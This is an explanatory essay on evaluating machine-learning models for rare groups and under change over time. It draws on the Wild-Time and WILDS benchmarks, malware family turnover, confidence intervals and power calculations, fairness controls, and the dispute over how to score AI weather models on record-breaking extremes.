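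Pretraining is the hardest leak to avoid, because many developers start from a network that somebody else has trained on text or images that may be newer than the cutoff. Yao and colleagues classified headlines from 2012 to 2018 with DistilBERT, a language model released in 2019. Holzinger and Colletti built all their text models on RoBERTa, also from 2019, even when they simulated much earlier cutoffs. On research papers from 2000 to 2025, most of their models lost only about three points on later years. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to RoBERTa's pretraining, which had already covered the vocabulary, an advantage that nobody building a model in 2005 had.

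This leak can distort a rare group's score far more than the average. If a model can state a rare fact only because it memorized it from a few documents, a few documents from after the cutoff may be enough to turn a wrong answer into a right one. The remedy is to use a network whose pretraining data end before the cutoff, or to move the cutoff past the end of the pretraining data. With a recent language model, the second option may leave only a few months of test data.

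### What Wild-Time found in 2022

Yao and colleagues trained models in two ways to check whether the later cases were simply harder. Their standard split used only years before the cutoff for training, while their mixed split used cases from all years. They tested both kinds of model on the later years.

| Task | Training years, held-out cases | Later years, standard split | Later years, mixed split |
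|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of person in portrait | 98.0% | 79.5% | 94.6% |
| Land use in satellite image | 58.1% | 54.1% | 57.8% |
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 90.9% | 72.9% | 91.0% |
| Readmission within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% | 57.2% |
| Category of headline | 79.4% | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Subject of research paper | 53.8% | 45.9% | 52.1% |

(For portraits, the paper prints 82.0% in the direct comparison, which is its figure elsewhere for a different training method. The conclusion is the same with either number.)

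Training on the later years recovered most of the loss in five of the six tasks. It should not have helped much if the later cases were simply harder, so difficulty alone can't explain those declines. The exception is readmission, which Yao and colleagues do not discuss. The mixed split did worse than the standard one on that task, so difficulty remains a possible explanation. The gains on the other tasks may be overstated, because the test set contained every case from the later years and the mixed training set drew on the same years, so some test cases may also have been training cases.

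The benchmark's main purpose was to compare thirteen training methods, including ordinary training, which ignores dates. Some of the others update the model one period at a time, and some look for patterns that hold across all periods. One, GroupDRO, treats each stretch of years as a group and concentrates on whichever has the highest loss. None was consistently better than ordinary training. On research papers, updating year by year raised accuracy on later titles from 45.9% to 50.3%, but on satellite images it scored 44.3%, compared with 54.1% for ordinary training. GroupDRO scored only 39.1% on the research papers. Protecting the worst period in the training data evidently does not necessarily protect the periods that follow.

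### Training period by test period

More recently, Holzinger and Colletti compared types of neural network in a grid of scores. Each row is a model trained on all data up to a cutoff, and each column is a test period. The diagonal contains scores on held-out cases from the latest training period, and the cells for later periods show how the model's performance changes over time.

On the yearbook portraits, convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns anywhere in an image, reached about 92.8% on the diagonal and dropped nearly 14 points on later years. The smallest plain network, which has no built-in assumptions about images, scored 69.3% on the diagonal and 62.3% on later years. Holzinger and Colletti call it the steadiest model of all, with a drop of only 7.1 points, but the convolutional networks still scored about 79% on later years. A developer who chose the model with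 the smallest drop would have picked a less accurate one. The accuracy curves do cross at the longest distances in time, where every model is close to guessing. Pretrained networks dropped between 7.9 and 10.4 points. Some of their steadiness may come from pretraining on modern photographs, which a developer with a cutoff in 1950 could not have had.

An evaluator can fill in the same grid for a single rare group. If accuracy falls along each row as the test period gets later, but models with a recent cutoff do well on those same periods, the problem is the model's age. If accuracy in one column is low in every row, including for models trained up to that date, the group's cases from that period may be hard for all the models. Many cells for a small group will contain few cases or none. Holzinger and Colletti leave a cell blank when it has too few cases, which is better than reporting an accuracy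 based on two portraits.

### When later cases may simply be harder

Iovine and colleagues turned this kind of grid into measures of how well a model keeps up. They write A(t, τ) for the accuracy of a model trained at time t and tested at time τ, and divide it by the accuracy of a reference model trained at τ itself:

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

If old and new models perform equally poorly on this year's cases, the ratio is 1, and the poor performance is due to the cases rather than the old model's age. Ratios above 1 count as 1. The stability horizon is the longest time after training at which the ratio is still above a chosen threshold. The temporal adaptation score is the old model's average accuracy over the next n periods divided by the reference models' average accuracy over the same periods.

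Their best example comes from the yearbook portraits. One model trained on portraits from around 1970 scored 99% on its own period and 77% on the following ones, a drop of 22 points. Its adaptation score was about 90%, so the reference models must have averaged about 86% (77 divided by 0.9). By this estimate, about 13 points of the drop came from harder portraits and only 9 from the model's age. Their plots of the portraits are consistent with this, since male and female faces overlap more in later decades.

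This is hard to reconcile with the mixed split, where a model trained on all years scored 94.6% on portraits from after 1970. The two studies used different models and periods, and each comparison has a weakness that favors its own conclusion. The mixed model may have trained on some of the test portraits. The reference models may have scored low because they had little training data, since the collection has only about 500 portraits a year from the early 1970s. A low A(τ, τ) can mean that the cases are hard or that there were too few of them to train on, and the ratio doesn't distinguish between these causes.

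This is a serious problem for rare groups, because a new reference model trained on only three cases from the group may do no better than the old model. The ratio of their accuracies will then be close to 1 even though both models fail, so the evaluator should report both accuracies next to the ratio. The stability threshold also matters. Iovine and colleagues set it at 0.6 for satellite images, so a model that has lost almost 40% of the attainable accuracy still counts as stable.

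Their third measure, the drift horizon, adds up the differences between a model's accuracy at training time and its accuracy later, and is the time at which the sum becomes large. Unlike the other two, it doesn't involve the reference model, so it can't separate age from difficulty. The horizon was about six years for nearly every method on the satellite images. Iovine and colleagues interpret this agreement as a common limit to adaptation, but it probably reflects the length of the observation period. They followed each model for at most six years and entered a 7 whenever the sum had not become large by then. For the model they describe in detail, eight of the ten entries are 7s.

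All three measures require labelled cases from the later period, so they can explain a decline afterwards but can't predict one.

### Malware and the turnover of groups

Malware families change from year to year, unlike the regions in the satellite data. Haque and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year for a test within the period. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were correct. For LightGBM, a widely used tree-based program, F1 was 97.5% within the period, 59.5% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.2% on apps from 2018 onwards. The share of malware it missed rose from under 2% to 64%, but it did not raise more false alarms. As with the portraits, scores did not fall steadily, and they were higher for 2019 to 2022 than for 2018.

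Besides a cutoff, a fair test of this kind needs harmless and malicious apps from the same months, or a detector can succeed by recognising old software. Haque and colleagues kept the monthly distribution for both kinds. The proportion of malware matters too. They aimed for equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps, whereas TESSERACT, an earlier malware study that they cite, used nine harmless apps for every malicious one. At LightGBM's error rates within the training period, about 97% of its alarms would be correct in an evenly balanced test, but only about 80% with nine harmless apps to one malicious. Balanced data include more malware families, which helps in studying rare ones, but the evaluator must then recalculate any figure that depends on the proportion of malware.

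Only 10 of the collection's 1,380 malware families appear in every year it covers up to 2024. The features of some of these, such as airpush, stayed fairly constant, while umpay's changed abruptly around 2017 and 2018. So a detector's decline has at least two causes: old families change, and new ones replace them.

An evaluator can separate change within families from turnover of families by scoring only the families that have cases on both sides of the cutoff and comparing the result with the score on all families. Yao and colleagues did something similar with headlines, keeping only the 11 of 41 news categories that occur in every year. Accuracy still fell by nine points, so change within lasting groups can lower accuracy considerably even without turnover. Their headline task doesn't measure what happens when a new category appears.

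In their main classification tests, Bai and colleagues also restrict the set of families, dropping every family with fewer than five apps. They divide the remaining apps into five parts, with each family spread across the parts. With analysts' labels, both of their classifiers identified the right family more than 96% of the time. But the division ignores dates, so a classifier can train on newer apps from the same family as the ones it is tested on. These results apply to known families with reliable labels, and a temporal split would be a harder test.

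Unreliable labels can hide turnover. Godfather, a family of banking malware, descends from an older one called Cerberus, and one labelling tool classed 145 Godfather apps as Cerberus. An evaluator who relied on that tool would wrongly believe that the model had already trained on this group. AVClass2, the tool Haque and colleagues used to assign families, also classed 75 Godfather apps as Cerberus, and it put 82 apps from a family called SilkBean under "fakeapp". Fakeapp is one of the ten families that seem to persist from year to year, so some of this persistence may come from a label that covers several families.

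New malware can also drop out of a test. Haque and colleagues count an app as harmless if no antivirus program on VirusTotal flags it, and discard it if one to three do. Bai and colleagues found apps from the Gigabud family that no program flagged. Under the first rule, these apps would be labeled harmless, and detecting them would count as a false alarm.

### Groups with no training cases or no test cases

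Of the 187 families that Bai and colleagues collected, 91 have fewer than ten apps. When a family has so few apps, often close together in time, the cutoff largely determines what the evaluator can measure. The following example uses four invented families.

| Family | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Train / test, cutoff end of 2022 | Train / test, cutoff end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 30 | 45 | 75 / 75 | 105 / 45 |
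| B | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 / 0 | 12 / 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 / 9 | 8 / 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 6 |

With the earlier cutoff, the test on family C measures how the model handles a family it has not trained on. With the later cutoff, the model has trained on C, but C has only one test case, so the measured accuracy can only be 0% or 100%. Confidence intervals, covered in the next section, show how imprecise such a figure is. Family B has no test cases under either cutoff, and D has no training cases.

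The evaluator should publish a table like this one, with training and test counts for every group, including the zeros. Unseen families such as D need a separate score. A detector may still flag them as malicious, because new malware often resembles old malware. A program that names families can't give them the right name, so the evaluator should measure how often it reports an unknown family instead of confidently choosing a wrong one. The aggregate score should also include these errors, since a deployed model would make them.

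The correct entry for B is "not tested", along with the result and date of the last test that included it. If the evaluator leaves the row out, worst-group accuracy can rise even though the model hasn't improved. For example, if B was the weakest family last year at 60% and the next weakest was at 85%, the reported minimum rises to 85% once B has no test cases, although the model may be as bad at recognising B as before. If B returns, nobody will have a recent figure for it.

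Rolling windows can help with C by letting the evaluator pool C's test cases over several cutoffs until there are enough for a usable estimate. Each window tests a different model, so the pooled estimate describes the developer's retraining routine, not any one version. Windows in which C was new should be kept separate from those in which it was familiar. The evaluator can also move the cutoff until C has enough cases on both sides, provided they choose it from the counts without looking at the scores. For some rare events no cutoff works, as when the only record-breaking storm of its kind falls within a weather model's training years.

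## Measuring groups you can name

After setting the dates, the evaluator should list the groups to measure before computing any scores. The list should include groups for which errors are especially harmful and groups whose cases may be exceptions to the common pattern, even if the training data contain many such cases. A group can be one category of a recorded variable, a combination of categories, or a range such as patients over 75. In medicine it can also consist of people similar to one particular patient, as van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* Groups defined by their outcome, such as record-breaking storms, need a different kind of scoring. If nobody recorded a group, the evaluator must find it before measuring it.

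A group's definition has to work the same way in every period. If a hospital changes how it records ethnicity, a group's error rate can jump even though neither the patients nor the model has changed.

Combining variables can soon produce groups too small to measure reliably. Five regions, four age bands and two sexes give 40 groups, and splitting these by four time periods gives 160 cells. A test set of 10,000 cases then has about 62 cases per cell on average, and far fewer in the rare combinations. It is usually better to report results for each variable separately and add only the combinations that someone already had a reason to worry about before the evaluation.

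Koh and colleagues faced this problem in WILDS, in a task on toxic online comments where the groups are comments that mention particular identities. They tripled the size of the test set and merged several identities, including gay, bisexual and transgender, into one LGBTQ group. They did not keep mental illness as a separate group because too few comments mentioned it. Each of the eight remaining groups had at least 500 toxic and 500 harmless comments. However, a good score on the merged group can hide a failure on comments about transgender people.

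For each group and period, the evaluator should report the number of cases, the number of errors, and the error rate with an interval. The evaluator should also report an interval for the change in the error rate since the first period.

### What fifty cases can show

Suppose a group makes up 0.5% of a test set of 10,000 cases. It has 50 cases, and the model gets five of them wrong. The measured error rate is 10%, but the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, contains every true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, where the standard error is calculated from the true rate. For a measured rate p in n cases, with z = 1.96, its limits are:

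(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For five errors in 50 cases, this gives 4.3% to 21.4%. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 1.7% to 18.3%. It is too optimistic for small groups, and with no errors its width is zero.

The table shows what happens if the error rate doubles in the next period, with 50 cases per period and with 200. The last column shows the two Wilson intervals combined using a standard method by Robert Newcombe.

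| Cases per period | Earlier error | Later error | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% (4.3% to 21.4%) | 20% (11.2% to 33.0%) | +10 (−4 to +24) |
| 200 | 10% (6.6% to 14.9%) | 20% (15.0% to 26.1%) | +10 (+3 to +17) |

With 50 cases per period, the data are compatible with both a small improvement and a severe decline. An evaluator who reports "no significant change" should also say that the data show very little about whether performance changed.

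It is better to work out the required sample size beforehand. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a change that is real. If the error rate goes from p₁ to p₂, the number of group cases needed in each period is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor of 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

| Error rises from 10% to | Group cases per period | Test cases per period for a 0.5% group |
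|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30 | 6,000 |
| 20% | 200 | 40,000 |
| 15% | 680 | 136,000 |

So 10,000 random test cases per period, 50 of them from the group, would be enough to catch a collapse but would have less than a 30% chance of detecting a doubling from 10% to 20%. If 10,000 new cases arrive each month, the evaluator has to collect them for four months before making that comparison. Pooling the months makes the test more sensitive, but it delays detection and averages over any change within the four months.

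A model often makes no errors on the test cases from a small group. If its true error rate on the group is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Fifty cases without an error therefore show only that the error rate is probably below 6%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 cases from the group without an error, or about 60,000 test cases in total if the group makes up 0.5% of them.

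### Fifty cases from ten patients

All these calculations assume independent cases. If the 50 cases are scans from ten patients, five from each, a model that misreads one scan will probably misread the same patient's other scans. The usual correction divides the number of cases by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per patient and ρ is the correlation between the model's errors on two cases from the same patient. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 50 scans give about as much information as 17 independent ones. The Wilson interval around a 10% error rate then runs from about 2.5% to 32%. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the 50 scans would give only as much information as ten independent ones.

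The same correction applies to near-identical copies of a malicious app or repeated pictures of a building. When clusters differ in size, the evaluator can instead draw random samples of whole patients, with replacement, and recalculate the error rate each time. The spread of the results gives the interval. With only ten patients, that interval is rough, and the remedy is to test on more patients, since more scans from the same ten help little.

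### The worst of many groups

Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% on each of 40 groups, and each group has 50 test cases. The chance that a given group has an observed error rate of 20% or more is about 2.5%, but the chance that at least one of the 40 does is about 63%. Worst-group accuracy therefore tends to look bad even when the model is equally accurate on every group, and more so when the groups are small and numerous. In the next period, the worst group's error rate will probably return to about 10%, and the developers may credit the improvement to whatever they changed in the meantime.

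One response is to make each test stricter with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. With 40 groups, each test uses 0.125% instead of 5%, and a group needs at least 13 errors in 50 cases to be flagged as having an error rate above 10%. The correction is valid even if the groups overlap, as long as the evaluator counts every comparison, including unreported ones. But it roughly doubles the number of cases needed to detect a rise from 10% to 20%, from 200 per period to about 410. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged groups, provided the tests are independent or positively correlated. It suits a first screening, after which the evaluator can test the flagged groups on new cases.

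Another option is to report a measure that is less erratic than the minimum. Koh and colleagues use the accuracy of the user at the 10th percentile for a WILDS task on product reviews. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a WILDS task on camera-trap photographs of wildlife and averages accuracy over the 35 locations with at least 50 images. It found the accuracy at the worst location "nearly degenerate", with or without the size limit. These measures are more stable, but they don't guarantee anything about the weakest group, because a tenth of users can fare worse than the 10th percentile and a size limit removes the rare groups.

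Pooling keeps every group but moves its estimate towards the average. Suppose past evaluations suggest that true error rates vary between groups with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points. Under the usual model for such data, the evaluator adds 35 imaginary cases to each group, 3.5 of them errors:

pooled estimate = (errors + 3.5) / (cases + 35)

A group with ten errors in 50 cases then has an estimated error rate of 15.9% instead of 20%. With 100 errors in 500 cases, the estimate would be 19.3%, because the average has less influence when there is more evidence. This method assumes that, before seeing the results, the evaluator had no reason to expect this group to differ from the others. That assumption is risky for rare groups. A group with four errors in five cases gets an estimate of 19%, which is sensible if the group is ordinary but badly misleading if the model really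 does fail on it. Pooling a group's results with its own earlier results can also mislead, because it hides a sudden decline. The evaluator should publish the raw counts beside any pooled figure.

Evaluators can get more real evidence about a rare group by choosing which cases to label. Establishing the correct answer for each test case is often the main expense. If the group is known before labelling, as a patient's age or an image's region usually is, the evaluator can label 200 cases from the group per period instead of 40,000 random cases. These 200 must be selected at random from within the group, because if staff label only cases that looked suspicious, the error rate will apply only to suspicious cases. In the aggregate score, the group's cases must be weighted by the group's real share of all cases. If the hospital has treated only 50 such patients, labelling can't provide evidence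 from any more.

### Synthetic test cases

Van Breugel and colleagues propose generating the missing cases. Their method, 3S testing, is designed for data in tables, such as patient records. The evaluator trains a generative model, a program that produces artificial records resembling real ones, on the whole real test set. The evaluator then uses it to generate many records from the small group, with outcomes, and measures the original model's accuracy on them. To estimate the uncertainty, the evaluator repeats this with several independently trained generators and uses the spread of the results.

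The generator has no information beyond the real test set, but it can use the relations between variables in the whole data set to fill in what the few group cases leave uncertain. Van Breugel and colleagues report that synthetic data estimated performance on small groups more accurately than the real test cases alone, and that the intervals contained the true value more often than those of other methods. In one of their examples, which concerned older Black people in a census data set, the few real test cases gave a badly wrong estimate of accuracy.

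The method shares pooling's main assumption, that what holds for the common cases mostly holds for the group. If the group is an exception, the generator may produce outcomes that follow the common pattern, and the model under test will look accurate because it makes the same mistake. Several generators trained on the same data can all make that mistake, so a narrow interval doesn't rule it out.

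The method can simulate an aging population by generating more old people, but van Breugel and colleagues exclude changes over time in the relation between inputs and outcomes from its scope. A generator trained on last year's test cases can't show how a new treatment has altered outcomes. Synthetic cases are most useful for deciding which groups are worth the cost of real labels.

### The satellite task by region and period

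The satellite task in WILDS combines a temporal split with five named regions, few and large enough for fairly precise estimates. Koh and colleagues had 76,863 training images, 11,327 test images from the same years and 22,108 from 2016 onwards. The results for ordinary training, averaged over three runs, look like this with all five regions and the changes added:

| Region | Same years as training | 2016 onwards | Change in points |
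|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% | −6.7 |
| Worst region | 58.3% | 32.3% | −26.0 |

(The worst-region figure of 58.3% is slightly below Europe's because it averages the lowest score in each run, and the lowest region was not always the same.)

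Worst-region accuracy fell by 26 points, but that figure roughly compares Europe in the first period with Africa in the second. Africa's own accuracy fell by almost 37 points. Tracking only worst-group accuracy will understate the decline of any group that started out strong.

Worst-region accuracy had already dropped on the images from 2013 to 2015, which Koh and colleagues reserved for validation. It was 48.9% on these images, compared with 59.2% on validation images from the training years. Average accuracy fell less, from 61.2% to 59.5%.

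Africa's decline is far larger than the uncertainty from either the limited number of test images or the variation between training runs. The regional and overall accuracies together imply that about 2,500 of the later test images came from Africa. If the images were independent, the 95% interval would be about 1.8 points either side of 32.3%. The real interval is wider because the original collection contains series of pictures of the same places, which are separate cases in WILDS. Koh and colleagues also give a standard deviation of 1.25 points, but this measures only the variation between training runs. A one-point difference between training methods could be noise.

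Researchers still use the task. In 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) used its worst-region score to compare ways of adapting CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. The scores have risen considerably since 2020, mostly with such pretrained networks:

| Method | Network | Average, later images | Worst region |
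|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Koh and colleagues) | DenseNet-121 | 53.0% | 32.3% |
| LADDER (2026) | ResNet-50 | 50.2% | 31.5% |
| L2C (2025) | Large CLIP | 61.4% | 46.7% |
| AutoFT (2024) | Large CLIP, higher resolution | see below | 51.8% |

LADDER, the method of Jiang and colleagues, combines classifiers trained on different years, giving more weight to years whose images resemble the new ones. Compared with ordinary training on the same network, it raised average accuracy from 46.7% to 50.2% but worst-region accuracy only from 30.7% to 31.5%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Chi, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces L2C, which leaves CLIP unchanged, trains a smaller network beside it, and uses 16 unlabelled images to adapt to each new domain. With pretraining but no training on the task, the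 same large CLIP model scored only 13.3% on its worst region.

*AutoFT* (2024) has the highest of these scores. It searches for a good training objective by testing candidates on up to 1,000 labelled validation images from the years after the training period, so it gets some help from newer images. The paper also lists 72.1% as accuracy on the training years, but this may be the average on later images. Its corresponding figure for GroupDRO is 51.2%, which is close to the 52.1% that Koh and colleagues measured on later images and well below their 59.4% for the training years. If 72.1% is the average on later images, the gap between the average and the worst region is still about 20 points, almost the same as in 2020. The gap for L2C is about 15 points.

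Some of the progress may come from generally better models. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) plotted models' accuracy on the training years against their accuracy on later years and found that the points lay close to a line. Fine-tuned pretrained networks were further along the same line, whether the plot used average or worst-region accuracy. Small changes to the training settings also raised the satellite baseline by a relatively large margin, according to *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, which found that developers need to choose settings separately for each score. A model tuned for average accuracy is therefore a poor baseline for a method tuned for the worst region. CLIP's pretraining images may also be newer than anything in the test set, since CLIP dates from 2021.

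### When the best possible model is unequal

A large, statistically significant difference in performance between groups doesn't prove that the model is at fault. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, showing that even the best possible predictor generally performs unequally when groups differ in their inputs or outcomes.

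Suppose low-risk patients have a 5% chance of a complication and high-risk patients a 30% chance, whichever group they belong to. The best yes-or-no prediction for every patient is "no complication", and it is wrong for 5% of the first kind and 30% of the second. In the common group, 80% of patients are low-risk, so the error rate is 10%. In the rare group only 20% are, so the error rate is 25%. No model with the same inputs could do better for either group. The difference comes from confounding: the groups have different mixes of risk, and risk affects the error rate. (The veterans' surgery data had the reverse problem, with fewer complications in the smaller group, women.)

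Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend adding a weighted evaluation to the ordinary comparison. The evaluator chooses a control variable V, in this case risk, and gives each case in the whole population a weight proportional to the probability that a case with the same V belongs to the group. If the rare group makes up 10% of patients, a high-risk patient gets about eleven times the weight of a low-risk one. The weighted population then has the same mix of risk as the rare group. The test statistic is:

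T = performance in the group − weighted performance in the population

In the example both error rates are 25%, so T is zero and the difference in risk explains the whole gap. Suppose instead that the rare group's high-risk patients had an error rate of 40%. The group's overall error rate would be 33%, and T would be about 5.5 points. T is smaller than the 8-point excess over the common group because it compares the rare group with the whole population, which includes the rare group's own patients.

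The right control depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues apply the terms for shifts over time to differences between groups. For a model that doesn't use group membership as an input, controlling for the inputs X explains the performance gap if the groups differ only in how common each input is. Controlling for the outcome Y explains it if they differ only in how common each outcome is. If the same inputs lead to different outcomes in different groups, neither control is enough. The evaluator can then control for the model's score, which tests whether people with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome equally often in every group.

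They tried this on US census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. In predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, differences in the inputs explained much of the gap in performance, and adding race as an input helped only slightly. In predicting enrolment in public health insurance, differences in the inputs generally didn't explain the gap, and adding race improved predictions for nearly every group. In the income task, the predicted probabilities were inaccurate for people in the "Other" category. Training a separate model for each group reduced this problem, but adding race as an input did not, possibly because the data contained relatively few people in that category.

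A T of zero doesn't rule out a fault in the model, though. A model may predict badly for all high-risk patients because the training data contained few of them. If the rare group consists mostly of such patients, it is affected most, yet controlling for risk still gives a T of zero. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't separate this kind of poor fit from errors that no model could avoid. For rare groups, poor fit is the main thing to suspect. The method also fails when the inputs nearly identify the group, since the weighted population then consists almost entirely of the group itself. If the data misrepresent the population, for example because one group reaches hospital only when severely ill, neither the weighted comparison nor the ordinary one is reliable without assumptions about how people got into the data.

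Satellite images may well reveal which region they show, so controlling for the images would largely compare Africa with itself. The evaluator could control for land use instead, because Koh and colleagues found many more single homes and fewer recreational facilities among the African images. But a stable difference in land use can't explain why Africa went from one of the best regions in the earlier years to the worst in the later ones, and the researchers found no comparably large change in land use between the periods across the data set. The results of the model trained partly on later images are stronger evidence. Its accuracy in its worst region was 48.6%, so its accuracy in Africa was at least that high. Better training data could therefore have prevented at least 16 points of the 37-point drop in Africa.

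## Scoring rare extremes fairly: the dispute over weather models

An evaluator can sort patients by age or images by region before the model makes any prediction, but can't identify record-hot days until the weather has happened. A test on record-hot days alone therefore selects its cases by their outcome, which can make the worse of two forecasts look better. Much of a recent dispute over AI weather models is about this problem.

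### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose the outcome is the amount by which Thursday's temperature departs from normal, and that it is the sum of a predictable part and noise. The two parts are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Forecast A gives the predictable part, and no forecaster can do better on average. Forecast B gives the predictable part plus 1. A's error is just the noise, so its mean squared error is 1. B has an additional constant error of 1, which raises its mean squared error to 2.

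In the cases where the outcome was 3, the two parts must add up to 3. Since they have the same distribution, each averages 1.5 in these cases, with a variance of 0.5. A is therefore 1.5 too low on average, and its mean squared error is 1.5² + 0.5 = 2.75. B is only 0.5 too low on average, and its mean squared error is 0.5² + 0.5 = 0.75, so B scores better even though it is the worse forecast overall. B has the lower mean squared error at every outcome above 1, which is almost a quarter of all cases. A constant forecast of 3 would have no error when the outcome is 3, but its mean squared error over all cases would be 11.

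*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) describes how forecasters whom the public judges only on disasters have a reason to exaggerate, because nobody counts their false alarms. The same problem affects probability forecasts. If an evaluator scores them only on days when a record was broken, a forecaster gets the best score by announcing a 100% chance of a record every day.

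### The models and their names

The physics-based model in the dispute is the IFS, the forecasting system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its HRES forecast is a single high-resolution run, while the IFS ensemble consists of 50 runs with small variations. The share of those 50 runs that produce a heatwave serves as the forecast probability of a heatwave.

AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that goes back decades. Some produce a single forecast, which makes them deterministic, and others produce an ensemble. The same models appear under several names, which Google lists in its guide for developers:

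| Name in research papers | Google's name | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | WeatherNext Graph | Single forecast |
| GenCast | WeatherNext Gen, also written WeatherGen | Ensemble |
| FGN (functional generative network) | WeatherNext 2 | Ensemble |

WeatherGen is the operational version of GenCast. Google fine-tuned it on HRES-fc0, the estimates of current weather from which HRES forecasts start.

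### Two studies that found AI models weak on extremes

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones. They trained one version of FourCastNet, a deterministic AI model, on all the data, and other versions on data with Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones removed, either everywhere or in a single ocean basin. They tested every version on Category 5 storms.

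All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so an aggregate score could not have distinguished them. But the version trained on no strong storms could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. The versions trained without strong storms from only one basin had some skill in that basin, presumably because they had learned from strong storms in other basins.

Sun and colleagues also selected their test storms by outcome. That matters less here because they compared versions of one model that differed only in their training data, so the storms missing from that data are the likely cause of the failure. The experiment is limited because it covers only one early deterministic model.

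In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues published a broader comparison, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, which tested HRES against three deterministic AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. They defined a record as a value beyond the 1979–2017 maximum for the location, and found 162,751 heat records in 2020. HRES had smaller errors on records than the AI models, which underestimated both how often records occurred and how extreme they were.

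The case count overstates the amount of independent evidence, since one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring grid cells. The forecaster's dilemma is a larger concern. Zhang and colleagues knew about it and added a check that selected cases by forecast rather than by outcome.

Such a check catches exaggeration. In the example, the outcome averages 3 when forecast A is 3, but only 2 when forecast B is 3. However, each model's own forecasts then determine which cases it is tested on, so a model that seldom forecasts a record is hardly tested. Zhang and colleagues kept their conclusion that HRES was better on records.

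### A mean and a single run

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in October 2026 with *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. They argue that Zhang and colleagues compared two different kinds of forecast. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the mean of all the outcomes that could follow from today's weather. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34°C or 40°C, the model's best prediction is 37°C, even if 37°C itself is unlikely. HRES is a single simulation of how the weather might develop, so it can predict 40°C or miss the heat altogether.

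We can extend the earlier example to test this argument. Forecast A is a perfect mean. We can represent a single run as the predictable part plus fresh noise, drawn independently from the same distribution as the real noise. Outcomes of 3 or more occur in 1.7% of cases.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error when the outcome is 3 | How often the forecast is 3 or more | Share of outcomes of 3 or more that it catches |
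|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (mean) | 1 | 2.75 | 0.13% | 5% |
| B (mean plus 1) | 2 | 0.75 | 2.3% | 37% |
| Single run | 2 | 3.75 | 1.7% | 16% |

Wessel and colleagues are right about frequency. The perfect mean reaches 3 less than a tenth as often as the outcome does, while the single run reaches it as often as the outcome. An evaluator who counts forecast records will therefore find that even a perfect mean "underestimates" them. The mean's average shortfall also grows with the outcome, from 1.5 at an outcome of 3 to 2 at an outcome of 4.

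Their argument doesn't fully explain the errors, though. They attribute the low error of HRES on records to a single run not being pulled towards the mean. But in the table the single run has a *larger* squared error than the mean, even when the outcome is 3, because its average shortfall is the same and the fresh noise adds to the error. Something else must explain how a single run can beat a mean on records. The single run may have better information or forecast higher values, as forecast B does, or the AI model's mean may be too low in extreme conditions.

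Results from Wessel and colleagues also suggest that HRES differs from a typical single run. In more than 80% of record-breaking cases, HRES was above the mean of the IFS ensemble, whereas a run drawn at random from the ensemble would be above it only about half the time. One possible reason is resolution. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ensemble's grid points were about 18 km apart in 2022, compared with 9 km for HRES. The ensemble also tended to be too cool. So the comparison by Zhang and colleagues was unfair in one respect, but that alone doesn't explain all of HRES's advantage.

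### Scores that count every case

Evaluators can avoid the dilemma by fixing a threshold before the test, as with any list of groups, and scoring every forecast against it, including those for days without an extreme. Wessel and colleagues set a threshold for each grid cell, month and hour of the day from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017. Their records therefore include unusually warm nights in January as well as summer heatwaves.

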